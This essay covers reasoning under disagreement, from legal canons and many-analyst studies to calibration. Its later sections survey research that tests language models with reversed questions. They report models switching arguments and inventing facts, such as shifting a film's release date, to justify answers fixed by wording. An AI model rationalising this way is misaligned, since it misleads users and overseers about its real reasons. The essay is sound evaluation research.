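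A stricter principle would require you to lower your confidence in your conclusion about a claim if, setting aside your reasoning about it, you would expect a significant chance of ending up with a false belief. Schoenfield rejects this principle because it would require people to give up their beliefs in every permissive case, which would leave no permissive cases. A defender of uniqueness can agree that this follows, but keep the principle and reject permissivism.

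Two people can agree that "if A, then B" and validly draw opposite conclusions from it. Someone who is surer of A than of not-B will conclude B, which is modus ponens, while someone who is surer of not-B will conclude not-A, which is modus tollens. Philosophers say that "one man's modus ponens is another man's modus tollens", and the essay *One Man's Modus Ponens* collects dozens of examples.

The essay borrows a mathematical example from Timothy Gowers. If some fraction squared equals 2, then some whole number is both even and odd, so mathematicians conclude that there is no such fraction. If some number squared equals −1, then that number is not positive, negative or zero, yet mathematicians keep it and call it *i*. The arguments look alike, but there is a good reason to treat them differently. A whole number can't be both even and odd, whereas nothing in the second equation requires its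 solution to lie on the ordinary number line.

A method of reasoning can be sound even if it sometimes accepts a strange conclusion and sometimes rejects the premises that led to it. We need to know whether the person using it has a reason for choosing one response over the other that she would also accept when she disliked the result.

### Paired rules for reading statutes

Lawyers have argued about a similar problem for decades. Courts interpret statutes using short maxims called canons. Llewellyn (1950), in *Remarks on the Theory of Appellate Decision and the Rules or Canons*, listed 28 pairs of canons under the headings "thrust" and "parry". One thrust requires a court to give effect to plain and unambiguous language, but its parry allows an exception if a literal reading would lead to absurd results or defeat the statute's obvious purpose. Another thrust requires a court to give effect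 to every word, but its parry lets the court discard words that were inserted by mistake or that contradict the rest of the statute.

Suppose a statute bans "cars, vans and motorcycles" from a park, and a man rides through on an electric scooter. His lawyer can cite the canon that mentioning one thing excludes others, so the ban does not cover scooters. The prosecutor can reply with the opposing canon that Llewellyn listed, that a statute may mention a few things only as examples. Both canons are respectable, and the judge can't choose between them using the canons alone.

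Llewellyn, who taught law at Columbia University, once counted 26 different ways in which a good state court handled its own precedents on a single day. He considered all of them correct, and he did not accuse judges of cheating. He thought an advocate has to win the judge over by other means, above all by showing that a reading makes good sense of the situation and that the statute's language can bear it. He estimated that in about six out of ten appeals, the court sees what makes sense so clearly that it sorts the authorities almost automatically.

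According to *Legal Realism and the Canons Revival*, Llewellyn largely persuaded the legal community that the canons are indeterminate and that judges use them to justify decisions reached in other ways. But Sinclair (2006), in *Only a Sith Thinks Like That*, complained that nobody had examined Llewellyn's pairs of opposing canons in detail. He examined the first seven pairs and found that six could not seriously clash, because the two canons in each apply under different conditions. The fifth pair could clash, but Sinclair suspected that Llewellyn had made up one of its canons to contradict the other.

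The seventh pair shows how he separates them. The thrust is that a statute creating a new liability does not apply to past conduct. The parry is that a court should apply a remedial statute to the past if doing so promotes justice. Sinclair's example of the parry comes from nineteenth-century Ireland, where a House of Lords ruling voided many marriages celebrated by Presbyterian ministers. Parliament then passed statutes confirming those marriages from the beginning. These statutes upset nobody's plans because they gave people the law they thought they had been living under, whereas a new liability for past conduct would upset the plans of people who had relied on the old law.

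A doctor may prescribe one drug to raise blood pressure and another to lower it, but this doesn't mean that medicine can justify anything. Sinclair's analysis gives the canons a similar defence. But he resolves the conflict in the seventh pair by choosing one of three meanings of "remedial", and courts do not always choose the same one. In the case Llewellyn cited for the parry, the Texas court discussed the other meanings and refused to apply the statute retroactively. If judges can choose what a rule's conditions mean, they regain some of the freedom those conditions were supposed to remove.

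*Dueling Canons* (Krishnakumar, 2016) studied how often the majority and the dissent in the same case used the same interpretive tool to support opposite outcomes in the US Supreme Court under Chief Justice John Roberts. The justices did this often with the meaning of the statute's text, and much less often with its legislative history or purpose, although those are reputed to be easier to manipulate. Krishnakumar also found that the canons of interpretation do not seem able to make justices vote against their ideology.

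This is evidence that the canons don't constrain judges, but it comes from an unusual set of cases. Hard cases dominate the Supreme Court's docket, and *Textualism's Defining Moment* counts at least twelve kinds of analytical choice that these cases leave open even to judges who try to go by the text alone. The canons might settle many easier disputes that never reach the Court. Two justices who disagree may also each be applying their own standards consistently. The link with ideology is more troubling, because a justice's politics should not affect what a statute means. But conservatives and liberals may sincerely hold different theories of interpretation, which would be a more innocent explanation for the link.

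### Competent analysts who disagree

Statisticians can study this kind of disagreement more directly by giving many people the same evidence and comparing their results. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn et al., 2018), 29 teams with a total of 61 analysts used the same football data to test whether referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Each team chose its own method.

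The teams expressed their answers as odds ratios, which here means the odds of a red card for a dark-skinned player divided by the odds for a light-skinned one. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The estimates ranged from 0.89, or slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players, to 2.93, or nearly three times the odds. The median was 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. If two of the teams were picked at random, there would be a 44% chance that one had reported a significant effect and the other hadn't.

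Much of the variation came from ordinary choices. The teams used 21 different combinations of covariates (other factors an analyst adjusts for, such as a player's position). Analysts' prior beliefs about the effect did not readily explain the differences. The teams were less divided than the count of 20 to 9 suggests, because none found a significant effect in the opposite direction. They disagreed mainly about the size of the effect and whether the data were strong enough to establish it.

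Nate Breznau and colleagues (2022) found a wider split in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*. They gave 161 researchers in 73 teams the same international survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams' estimates ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. Even after Breznau and colleagues recorded every decision they could identify in each team's work, more than 95% of the variation in the numerical results remained unexplained.

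These studies show that competent people can reach different answers even when nobody is paying them to reach a particular one, which makes it hard to infer a motive from a disagreement. But someone who wants a particular answer can choose from the same range of methods. An analyst who privately tried all 29 approaches to the red-card data could publish whichever result he preferred, significant or null, and defend every step without mentioning the other approaches.

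A better report would describe the whole range. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*, Silberzahn and his co-authors recommend that researchers who can't recruit dozens of teams do this with a specification curve or multiverse analysis, trying every defensible analysis of the data and seeing how often the result is significant. For the red cards, "about two-thirds of reasonable analyses find a significant effect, and the typical estimate is 1.31" is more informative than any one team's conclusion.

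A language model could also stand in for many teams, since it can easily analyse the same data repeatedly. Wide disagreement between its runs would be a good reason to distrust any one of them. Agreement between runs would be less reassuring than agreement between 29 separate teams, because the runs share any tendencies the model has.

### Defending an answer one did not give

The analysts had the evidence before they had an answer. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) studied people in the opposite situation. They asked 160 volunteers to mark on a paper survey, using a scale, how far they agreed with a series of moral statements. Some volunteers saw general principles and others saw current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism.

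The experimenters secretly reversed two of the survey's statements after each volunteer had rated them. When the volunteer turned the page, a strip of paper carrying the two statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing the reversed versions underneath. The volunteer's marks stayed in place, so someone who had strongly agreed that governments should be allowed to monitor email now appeared to have strongly agreed that they should be forbidden to. The experimenters then asked the volunteers to read aloud some of the statements, including the two reversed ones, and explain their answers.

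The volunteers missed most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one of the two. About 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original answer on at least one of the reversed statements. Psychologists call this choice blindness. The reasons these people gave for the opposite answer can't have been what led them to their first one.

Some of the moral questions were hard, so each position might be reasonable, but that doesn't justify the volunteers' change from one position to the other. They learned nothing relevant to surveillance while turning the page, and a strip of glued paper was enough to determine which side they argued for. Defending the new position may still have been reasonable, since a person who sees her own mark on a form has good evidence that she held that view a few minutes ago. She may defend it as she would any earlier judgement whose grounds she has half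 forgotten.

From a recording alone, we might take someone defending the reversed answer for a thoughtful person with a firm opinion. We know she first answered the opposite way only because Hall and his colleagues kept the original answers.

### How confident to be

On an ambiguous question, a careful reasoner's confidence will usually be near the middle. We can measure the penalty for confidence far from the middle with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% probability scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't.

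Now take a reasoner who says "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, whatever the truth, and who is 90% confident each time. He is right half the time by luck, so his expected score is

½ × 0.01 + ½ × 0.81 = 0.41.

Someone who admits to having no idea and always says 50% scores 0.25. A reasoner who confidently justifies opposite conclusions does considerably worse. If his confidence is *c*, his expected score is 0.25 + (*c* − 0.5)², so the penalty is small when his confidence is near 50%. At 60% confidence, his expected score is only 0.26.

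The table gives the expected scores of reasoners whose answers are better than chance.

| Share of answers that are right | Score at 90% confidence | Score at 60% confidence | Score for always saying 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

A reasoner who is always 90% confident has to be right more than 70% of the time to beat someone who always says 50%. On questions where nobody is right more than 60% of the time, the confident reasoner does worse, even with some real insight.

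Averaging removes the penalty. If we ask the coin-tossing reasoner the same question many times, about half of his answers will put the probability of "yes" at 90% and half at 10%. Their average is about 50%, which scores 0.25. This precaution is easy to take with a language model, provided that its answers vary from run to run. A model that settles on one side by chance and stays there will appear consistent.

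A permissivist might object that if her standards support a firm belief about the dinosaurs, she is entitled to it, and the existence of other rational standards does not oblige her to lower her confidence to 50%. She can say this about one question. But if she is just as confident about 200 ambiguous questions and her answers are right half the time, her standards have not led her to the truth, although she expected them to.

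Moderate confidence is also easy to fake. A forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions where half the answers are "yes", because things she calls 50% likely happen 50% of the time. But her forecasts are useless, since she gives true and false claims the same confidence. A forecaster who says 80% for half the questions and 20% for the rest, and is right at those rates, is equally well calibrated but has a better Brier score (0.16 rather than 0.25, where lower is better). So calibration is of little use unless we also check discrimination, which is whether a forecaster gives true claims more confidence than false ones.

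Staying near the middle is a mistake when the evidence is clear. If the evidence justifies 95% confidence, a forecaster who says 95% has an expected Brier score of about 0.05, while one who says 50% scores 0.25 (lower is better). A language model trained to sound balanced could make this mistake on a large scale. To judge whether a middling answer is appropriate, we need separate evidence that the question is ambiguous, such as competent analysts reaching widely different results. Researchers who ask models the same question in opposite forms need to screen for ambiguous questions for the same reason.

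### Treating both sides alike

A reasoner who can defend either answer may still apply the same standards to both. We can test this by reversing what the evidence supports while keeping its quality the same. Suppose one group of readers gets a study finding that a tax reduced employment, and another gets a study with the same sample and method finding that the tax increased it. If opponents of the tax dismiss the sample as too small only when the result favours the tax, they are holding the two results to different standards.

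Unequal treatment can be justified. A study that finds evidence of telepathy deserves more suspicion than an equally careful study that finds none, because we already have strong reasons to doubt telepathy, and an error is the more likely explanation. Readers should distrust a result in proportion to how improbable it was beforehand, and should be able to say openly that this is their reason. It is less honest to invent a complaint about the method that they would never have raised against a more welcome result.

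The same test would work on the canons. A judge who treats the list in one statute as complete and the list in another as a set of examples may be following conditions like those Sinclair describes. To rule that out, we would give judges the same wording and facts and change only who benefits from a narrow reading. If they read "cars, vans and motorcycles" narrowly when the rider is a nurse on her way to work and broadly when he is a teenager annoying people, their choice of canon depends on their sympathies. Llewellyn might have accepted that difference if the ban's purpose was to stop people annoying one another. So to use the test, we also have to say which features of a case a judge may take into account.

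People who reject an argument because they dislike its conclusion deserve the same scrutiny. *One Man's Modus Ponens* warns that this move can end up justifying fanaticism, and quotes the philosopher Thomas Nagel on Alvin Plantinga's defence of Christian faith. In Nagel's account, Plantinga compares a believer faced with contrary biological evidence to a man accused of a crime who clearly remembers not committing it. The accused man may be right to trust his memory over the case against him. But a believer who uses this comparison should also allow it to followers of other religions, who will use it to defend beliefs that contradict his.

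### Changing the facts

A sound verdict depends on the relevant facts, so it should change when they do. If an analyst expects a company to fail because its debts are large and its margins are falling, we can give her a second version of the file with small debts and rising margins. If she still expects the company to fail, but for new reasons, she probably wasn't relying on the original ones.

We can run this test even when the original question has no known answer. Nobody knows the true effect of skin tone on referees in the red-card study, but a researcher could simulate one dataset in which skin tone makes no difference and another in which it doubles the odds of a red card, then give both to the 29 teams. A method that finds an effect only in the second dataset can distinguish the two cases when the data are clear enough. If all 29 teams passed and still disagreed about the real data,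 this would suggest that the real data are ambiguous. A team that reported an effect in both datasets would have a faulty method, whatever it concluded about the real data.

The verdict should also stay the same when something irrelevant changes. Many of Hall's volunteers failed this test. A reasoner has to pass both tests, because either one is easy to pass alone. A dogmatist passes this one by ignoring all changes, and a reasoner who is swayed by everything passes the other by responding to every change, relevant or not.

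People with different standards may disagree about which facts are relevant, so it helps to have them say in advance which facts would count, as Popper wanted of anyone who holds a theory. They should also say how much each fact would matter. If someone's confidence drops only from 90% to 88% after she loses her main argument, she has changed her mind slightly, but the change seems too small.

### Cases that were open and then closed

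Calibration on resolved cases is the most direct check we have, as long as the cases resemble the ones we care about. For example, we could give the analyst company files from ten years ago, with the names removed and only information available at the time, and ask which companies went bankrupt. General-knowledge questions are unsuitable because the evidence on them is unambiguous to anyone who looks it up. Language models are harder to test with old files because their training data may cover the bankruptcies, so they may identify the companies even without the names. Questions about events after the end of training avoid that problem, but we have to wait for the answers.

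A small number of cases is weak evidence of overconfidence. Suppose an analyst is 90% confident in each of 10 answers and gets 7 right. If her confidence were fully justified, she would still do this badly about 7% of the time. If she gets the same proportion right in a larger set, 35 out of 50, that chance falls below 1 in 10,000, so she is almost certainly overconfident.

A good record also helps with a problem Schoenfield concedes, that we can't justify our standards without relying on them. If an analyst correctly predicted whether each of 45 out of 50 companies would go bankrupt, people who weigh evidence very differently can see that her method worked. They may still disagree about whether it will work for a question about taxes or God.

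### Why one transcript cannot settle it

A single transcript can't show whether a language model weighs evidence well, because a model that doesn't could have written the same transcript and would differ only in other situations. For example, a model might discuss the evidence for and against approving a drug and conclude, with 90% confidence, that the regulator should approve it. A model that weighs evidence well could have written this, but so could one that would have recommended rejection if we had run it again, one that always recommends approval, or one that would have changed its answer if the user had mentioned owning shares in a competitor.

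Running the model again can rule out some of these possibilities. Suppose the model is either stable, giving its usual answer in 95% of runs, or erratic, giving each of two answers half the time, and we have no idea in advance which answer a stable model would usually give. A single transcript recommending approval is then equally likely from either. Five independent runs would all give the same answer about 77% of the time with the stable model and about 6% of the time with the erratic one, so five matching answers are about 12 times as likely to come up if the model is stable. But a model that recommends approval for every drug also gives five matching answers. To detect that, we would have to change the drug trial's results and see whether the recommendation changes.

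A reader can still find some errors in a single transcript, such as a misquotation from the trial, a step that doesn't follow, or a low death rate used as evidence for the drug in one paragraph when the next dismisses death rates as unreliable. In a passage quoted in *One Man's Modus Ponens*, Gary Drescher distinguishes countering an argument, which means giving another argument for the opposite conclusion, from invalidating it, which means finding a false premise or a step that doesn't follow. Invalidating the transcript's argument would remove it as a reason to approve the drug, but the drug might still deserve approval for other reasons.

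## Asking a model the same question in opposite forms

One simple way to get a second transcript is to reverse the question. If a model answers "yes" both when we ask whether the Nile is longer than the Danube and when we ask whether the Danube is longer than the Nile, at least one of its answers is wrong. We can know this without knowing the length of either river.

### Proving an error without knowing the answer

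Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put this idea into a general form. Suppose that whenever some inputs x₁, x₂, … stand in a relation P, the true answers y₁, y₂, … must stand in a relation Q:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(y₁, y₂, …).

A tester looks for inputs that satisfy P and checks whether the model's answers satisfy Q. The true answers to such inputs always satisfy Q, so if the model's answers don't, at least one is wrong, though the test doesn't show which. In the river example, P holds when two questions differ only in the order of the rivers, and Q holds when the answers are not both "yes". The same reasoning works for probabilities. To be consistent, a forecaster who gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup had to give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage.

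Fluri and his co-authors wanted to test systems that outperform the people checking them, so they began with chess. Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human, scores a position from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change either side's chances, so the score should stay the same. In a random sample of 200,000 such positions, Leela's scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5 in about one of every 1,100.

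They then searched for failures with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters positions and keeps the ones that cause the most disagreement. On a stronger setting of Leela, differences above 0.75 appeared in 0.09% of the algorithm's positions, nine times the 0.01% rate in random ones. But the algorithm found fewer differences above 0.05 than random search did (8.9% of positions against 15.0%), so its advantage was in finding severe failures.

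Language models did much worse at forecasting. Fluri and his co-authors asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for the probability that each of 175 events would happen and, separately, for the probability that it would not. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but the total was off by more than 20 percentage points for 52.6% of the events with GPT-3.5-turbo and 10.9% with GPT-4. In another experiment, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects based on their criminal records, then asked again with versions of each record that were clearly better or worse. In 78 cases, it refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one.

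These models are long out of date, but the bail experiment shows that researchers can run the test without deciding whether any of the suspects deserved bail.

### Reversed comparisons

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, used reversed questions to study the reasons models give as well as their answers. They built 4,834 pairs of yes/no questions about little-known books, films, people and places. One question asks whether Lota, in Chile, has a larger area than Buffalo, New York, and its partner swaps the two cities. The models had to think step by step before answering. The researchers collected 10 answers to each question, or 20 per pair.

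A model that doesn't know the answer will sometimes contradict itself by chance, so the researchers flagged a pair only if it met three criteria. First, the model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points, meaning that at least 15 of its 20 answers to the pair were the same, "yes" or "no". Second, the model had to lean toward "yes" or "no" by at least 5 percentage points across all questions of that type, such as all those asking which of two books is shorter. Third, the correct answer to the question it got wrong more often had to go against that lean.

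A model that tossed a fair coin for every answer would meet the first criterion on about 4% of pairs, and the other two criteria would exclude at least half of those. The criteria therefore identify a systematic tendency fairly well.

GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, with 13.49% of pairs flagged (about 650). Claude 3.5 Haiku had 7.42% and Gemini 1.5 Pro had 6.54%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate, with two flagged pairs (0.04%), when it could use up to 1,024 tokens (word pieces) to think before replying. Without that thinking, its rate was 1.84%.

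More thinking did not always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose to 0.25% with a budget of 64,000 tokens. With 1,024 tokens, the model had declined to answer for lack of information at least once in 10 tries on 27% of the questions, compared with only 6.5% at the larger budget. Arcuschin and colleagues read the transcripts and found that on some of these questions, the longer reasoning ended in made-up grounds for a "yes" or a "no". So the low rate at 1,024 tokens came partly from admitting ignorance, which is good but is different from reasoning consistently.

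### A river and a salt flat

The Ajay River is in India, at about 23° north, and the Salar de Arizaro is a salt flat in Argentina, at about 24° south. Arcuschin and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the river is south of the salt flat. It correctly answered "no" 198 times out of 200, usually by comparing latitudes. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, the correct answer was "yes", but the model answered "no" 126 times out of 200. The reasoning in many of these responses was that the two places are on different continents, so neither can meaningfully be south of the other.

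Neither argument looks suspicious on its own. A reader who saw only the second might think the model was just being a little pedantic. But if "south of" makes no sense across continents, the same objection applies to the first question. The model compared latitudes there, and applied the stricter standard only where it led to "no".

Arcuschin and colleagues call this switching arguments. They found a clearer case when they asked Gemini 1.5 Pro whether the ZIP code 94531 lies west of 95148. In two of ten answers, the model supported "yes" by saying that ZIP codes rise from west to east, so the lower number must be further west. When they asked whether 95148 lies west of 94531, it supported "yes" in three of ten answers by saying that ZIP codes rise from east to west, so the higher number must be further west.

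The other common pattern is altering facts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking compared the release dates of two Indian films, *Taal* and *Puratchikkaaran*. In all 25 answers to one question, it said that *Taal* came out later, and in 23 of 25 answers to the reversed question, it said that *Puratchikkaaran* did. It always dated *Taal* correctly to 1999 but dated *Puratchikkaaran* before or after 1999 to fit the answer. When Arcuschin and colleagues asked only for the release date of *Puratchikkaaran*, the model without extended thinking said it didn't have that information. With extended thinking, it gave a different year almost every time. Its thinking expressed some doubt about the dates in about a third of the comparisons, but its final replies never did.

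### Whether the answer came before the reasons

These cases may be rationalisation, where something in the wording fixes the answer and the model then produces reasons for it. Arcuschin and colleagues favour this explanation but concede that they have not established whether the answer or the reasons came first. The wording might instead change which facts the model recalls, and its reasoning from those facts might then determine the answer.

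The film example fits this alternative fairly well. The model had no reliable date for *Puratchikkaaran*, and the word "later" in the question may have made it more likely to recall a late date. If so, the stated reasons did produce the answer, and the error came from the model's memory.

Biased recall fits the river example badly, because the model placed the river and the salt flat correctly in both versions. Arcuschin and colleagues looked at the eight models with at least 30 flagged pairs. In the median model, 18% of the flagged pairs showed switched arguments with no change in the facts, which recall can't explain, but 52% showed altered facts alone. Arcuschin and colleagues argue that these changes are too selective to be independent lapses of memory. They are, but lapses wouldn't be independent if the wording biased recall. Probes can also partly predict a model's lean before its reasoning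 starts, and *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that models sometimes commit to an answer in advance on other tasks.

Putting both release dates in the question could separate the two explanations. The model would then have nothing to recall, so recall could not explain any remaining tendency to say "yes" to both versions.

Ambiguous questions can also distort the results, because a model can reasonably read the same phrase differently in two places. Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to filter out ambiguous pairs and revised the filter after each of five rounds of manual inspection. This reduced the range of rates from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%, so ambiguity accounted for much of the early results. One of them labelled a sample of pairs without seeing the filter's output and estimated that about 2% of the pairs that pass the filter are still ambiguous.

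That is too little to explain GPT-4o-mini's 13.49%. But 2% of 4,834 is about 97 pairs, more than the roughly 89 flagged in total for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking. Ambiguous pairs are probably more likely than clear ones to draw contradictory answers, so they could make up a large share of the flagged pairs in the most consistent models. One published example is ambiguous because it compares the areas of two cities, and one of them, Mérida in Venezuela, covers 27 km² according to Spanish Wikipedia but 59 km² according to the English version. However, Arcuschin and colleagues compared the answers for 227 flagged pairs by hand and thought the vast majority showed real unfaithfulness.

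To check whether the flags were due to chance, the researchers took the eight models with the lowest rates and collected 100 answers to each question in their flagged pairs. On average, 76% of a model's flagged pairs met the criteria again. Counting every pair equally gives a lower figure, roughly 70%, because the two models whose pairs all met the criteria again had only two and seven pairs. Some of the original flags were therefore due to chance, but most were not, since a model that answered by coin toss would almost never meet the criteria with that many answers.

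They also tried letting the models answer "N/A" if neither "yes" nor "no" was clearly right.

| Model | Flagged pairs, "yes" or "no" only | Flagged pairs, "N/A" allowed | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | 12.81% | down 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | 4.76% | down 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | 1.03% | down 53% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | 1.84% | 2.01% | up 9% |
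| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% | 0.06% | down 88% |

Being forced to choose seems to explain most of ChatGPT-4o's few contradictions and about half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's, but almost none of GPT-4o-mini's. On balance, rationalisation is a good explanation for some of the flagged pairs in the weaker models, and the switched arguments are the best evidence for it. There is much less evidence for it in the models with rates below 1%.

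### Moral dilemmas with the wording reversed

All the models in that experiment date from 2024 and 2025. The best evidence on newer models comes from moral dilemmas, where reasonable people disagree but each person's answers should be consistent.

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models' decisions depended on whether the wording made "yes" or "no" the answer that favoured a given course (yes–no bias), and the models preferred doing nothing to acting (omission bias). According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, both biases persisted when the researchers reworded the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways, while people's answers stayed relatively stable.

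Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, measured omission bias on 218 pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer, and a friend who knows how to kill it humanely is standing by. In the first version, the question is whether the driver will have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether the driver will stop him. Answering "no" to both leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and ends its suffering in the second. Eight models answered "no" to both on between 6.3% and 55.0% of the pairs. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, but it made the opposite contradiction, answering "yes" to both, on 22.7% of the pairs, more often than any other model.

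"Contradicted" may be too strong, because Lee and colleagues assume that a consistent agent must want the same outcome in both versions. Someone who thinks the decision belongs to the friend, or that causing a death is different from allowing one, can consistently answer "no" to both. Many moral philosophers hold the second view. The rates are also higher than they would be for ordinary dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which five simulated philosophers disagreed. The average rate of double "no" answers was 30% on these dilemmas and about 17% on random samples of all the valid ones.

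Their attempts to reduce the bias are more relevant to rationalisation. Asking a model to state a moral principle before applying it, or to think step by step, lowered the average rate of double "no" answers. Asking it to give a tentative answer, argue against that answer and then answer again raised the rate. This is surprising, since "consider the opposite" is standard advice for avoiding bias. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model which has already answered "no" may use the later reasoning to defend that answer. But the rate also rose when they asked models to imagine the reversed version before answering and, as they describe that prompt, the models had not yet given an answer they could defend.

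Models sometimes change their moral answers when nothing morally relevant has changed. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about language models' moral judgements do not hold up.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated several of these effects in ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna. Huang gave the models 20 dilemmas, sometimes asking whether they approved of a course of action and sometimes whether they opposed it. A model that answers "no" to both versions may tend to choose the word "no", choose whichever option is listed second, or reject whatever the question proposes. To tell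 these apart, Huang also varied the order of the options and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking switched off had the largest bias. On a scale where 0 means no bias and ±1 is the largest possible, its answers to the ordinary reversed questions had a bias of −0.91 toward "no". Of this, −0.70 came from the word itself and −0.21 from its position as the second option. When the labels were neutral, the model had no clear preference for rejecting what the question proposed. Its contradictions therefore came mostly from the answer words and their order, and had little to do with reasoning.

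GPT-5.6-Luna, with reasoning turned off, had the opposite problem. Its pull on the ordinary reversed questions was only −0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so it would have passed a standard test. With neutral labels, it showed a pull of +0.42 toward affirming whatever the question proposed. In the ordinary format, a pull away from the word "yes" had probably cancelled most of this. A model can therefore pass the reversed-question test because it has two biases that offset each other.

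Reasoning reduced these effects but did not remove them. Sonnet 4.5's pull moved 0.70 closer to zero, and Opus 5's moved 0.28 closer. Luna's preference for affirming fell from 0.42 to 0.22 at the highest reasoning setting Huang tried. Its pull on the ordinary questions barely changed, so someone using only those questions would have missed the improvement.

Two of Huang's other findings suggest that the models have fairly stable views despite their contradictory answers. Their answers to opposite questions were consistent when their ratings clearly favoured one course of action, and conflicted mainly when the ratings were nearly tied. He also had the models state their decisions in their own words, and used other models to classify those decisions. For the typical model, the decisions correlated at 0.87 with its separate numerical ratings of the two courses. It therefore seems wrong to conclude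 from a pair of contradictory "yes" answers that a model has no view and will argue for anything. Asking for the decision in free text is a sensible first check.

### Consistent and still wrong

A model's probabilities that an event will happen and that it won't should add up to 100%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures inconsistencies by how much money a trader could make from them. If a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election, a trader can sell it a ticket on each party for 60 cents and promise to pay $1 for the winning ticket. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1.

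Their full measure uses a market whose prices move as people trade. If a forecaster gives an event probability *p* and its denial probability *q*, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

This is zero when *p* and *q* add up to 1. For probabilities of 50% and 60%, it is about 0.01. For 89% and 1%, whose sum is also 10 points away from 100%, it is about 0.057, because an error of a given size matters more near certainty.

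Paleka and colleagues ran ten kinds of check and counted a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the check on an event and its denial more than half the time. It also failed nearly half the time on conservation of expected evidence, the rule that a forecaster's current belief must equal the weighted average of the beliefs she might hold after learning something.

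More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, but the relationship depended on the consistency check and the set of questions. On questions from forecasting websites, inconsistency in conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with Brier scores, where higher scores mean worse forecasts. For inconsistency between the probabilities given to an event and its negation, the correlation was 0.60 on those questions and −0.36 on questions drawn from news articles, where the more consistent forecasters were, if anything, slightly worse. Paleka and colleagues tested only a small group of forecasters, so these figures are rough.

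Reversing a question can reveal very little, because a forecaster who knows nothing can pass the check by always answering 50%. Her probabilities for an event and its denial add up to 100%, and she also satisfies conservation of expected evidence. She fails the check on conditional probabilities, because her two 50% judgements multiply to 25% but she gives the combined event 50%.

A model that rationalises consistently also passes tests that reverse the question. For example, training might leave a model with a fixed preference for one company's cars. It answers yes when asked whether they are safer than a rival's and no when asked whether the rival's are safer, citing the same crash tests both times. If the crash tests had favoured the rival, it would have given the same answers and cited something else. Reversing the question can't expose this bias because it is toward a company, and the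 method detects biases toward a word, a position or a form of question.

Arcuschin and colleagues accept this limit. They say their results measure "behavioural faithfulness", which they consider necessary but not sufficient for the stated reasons to match what happens inside the model. Their suggestion that developers train models to answer reversed questions consistently carries a risk for the same reason. This training might teach a model to weigh the evidence the same way both times, or only to recognise the reversed question and give an answer consistent with its original one.

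Experiments on forecasting give some reason to worry about the second outcome. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove contradictions between the probabilities given to an event and to its denial. The forecasts became more consistent on that check but not reliably more accurate. In an earlier experiment, Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to formulate the opposite question itself and answer both together. Large contradictions between the two answers fell from 10.9% of cases to 2.9%, but large violations of Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to 68.6%.

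## Whether a model's beliefs drift toward where they started

A model that always prefers the same company's cars passes the reversed-question test, but its preference may still affect how its confidence changes while it reasons. If it repeatedly starts mildly in favour of a claim and ends strongly in favour, we can predict that its confidence will rise before it begins reasoning. Conservation of expected evidence rules this out for a coherent reasoner, because if she knows that an hour's thought will leave her more confident, she should be more confident already.

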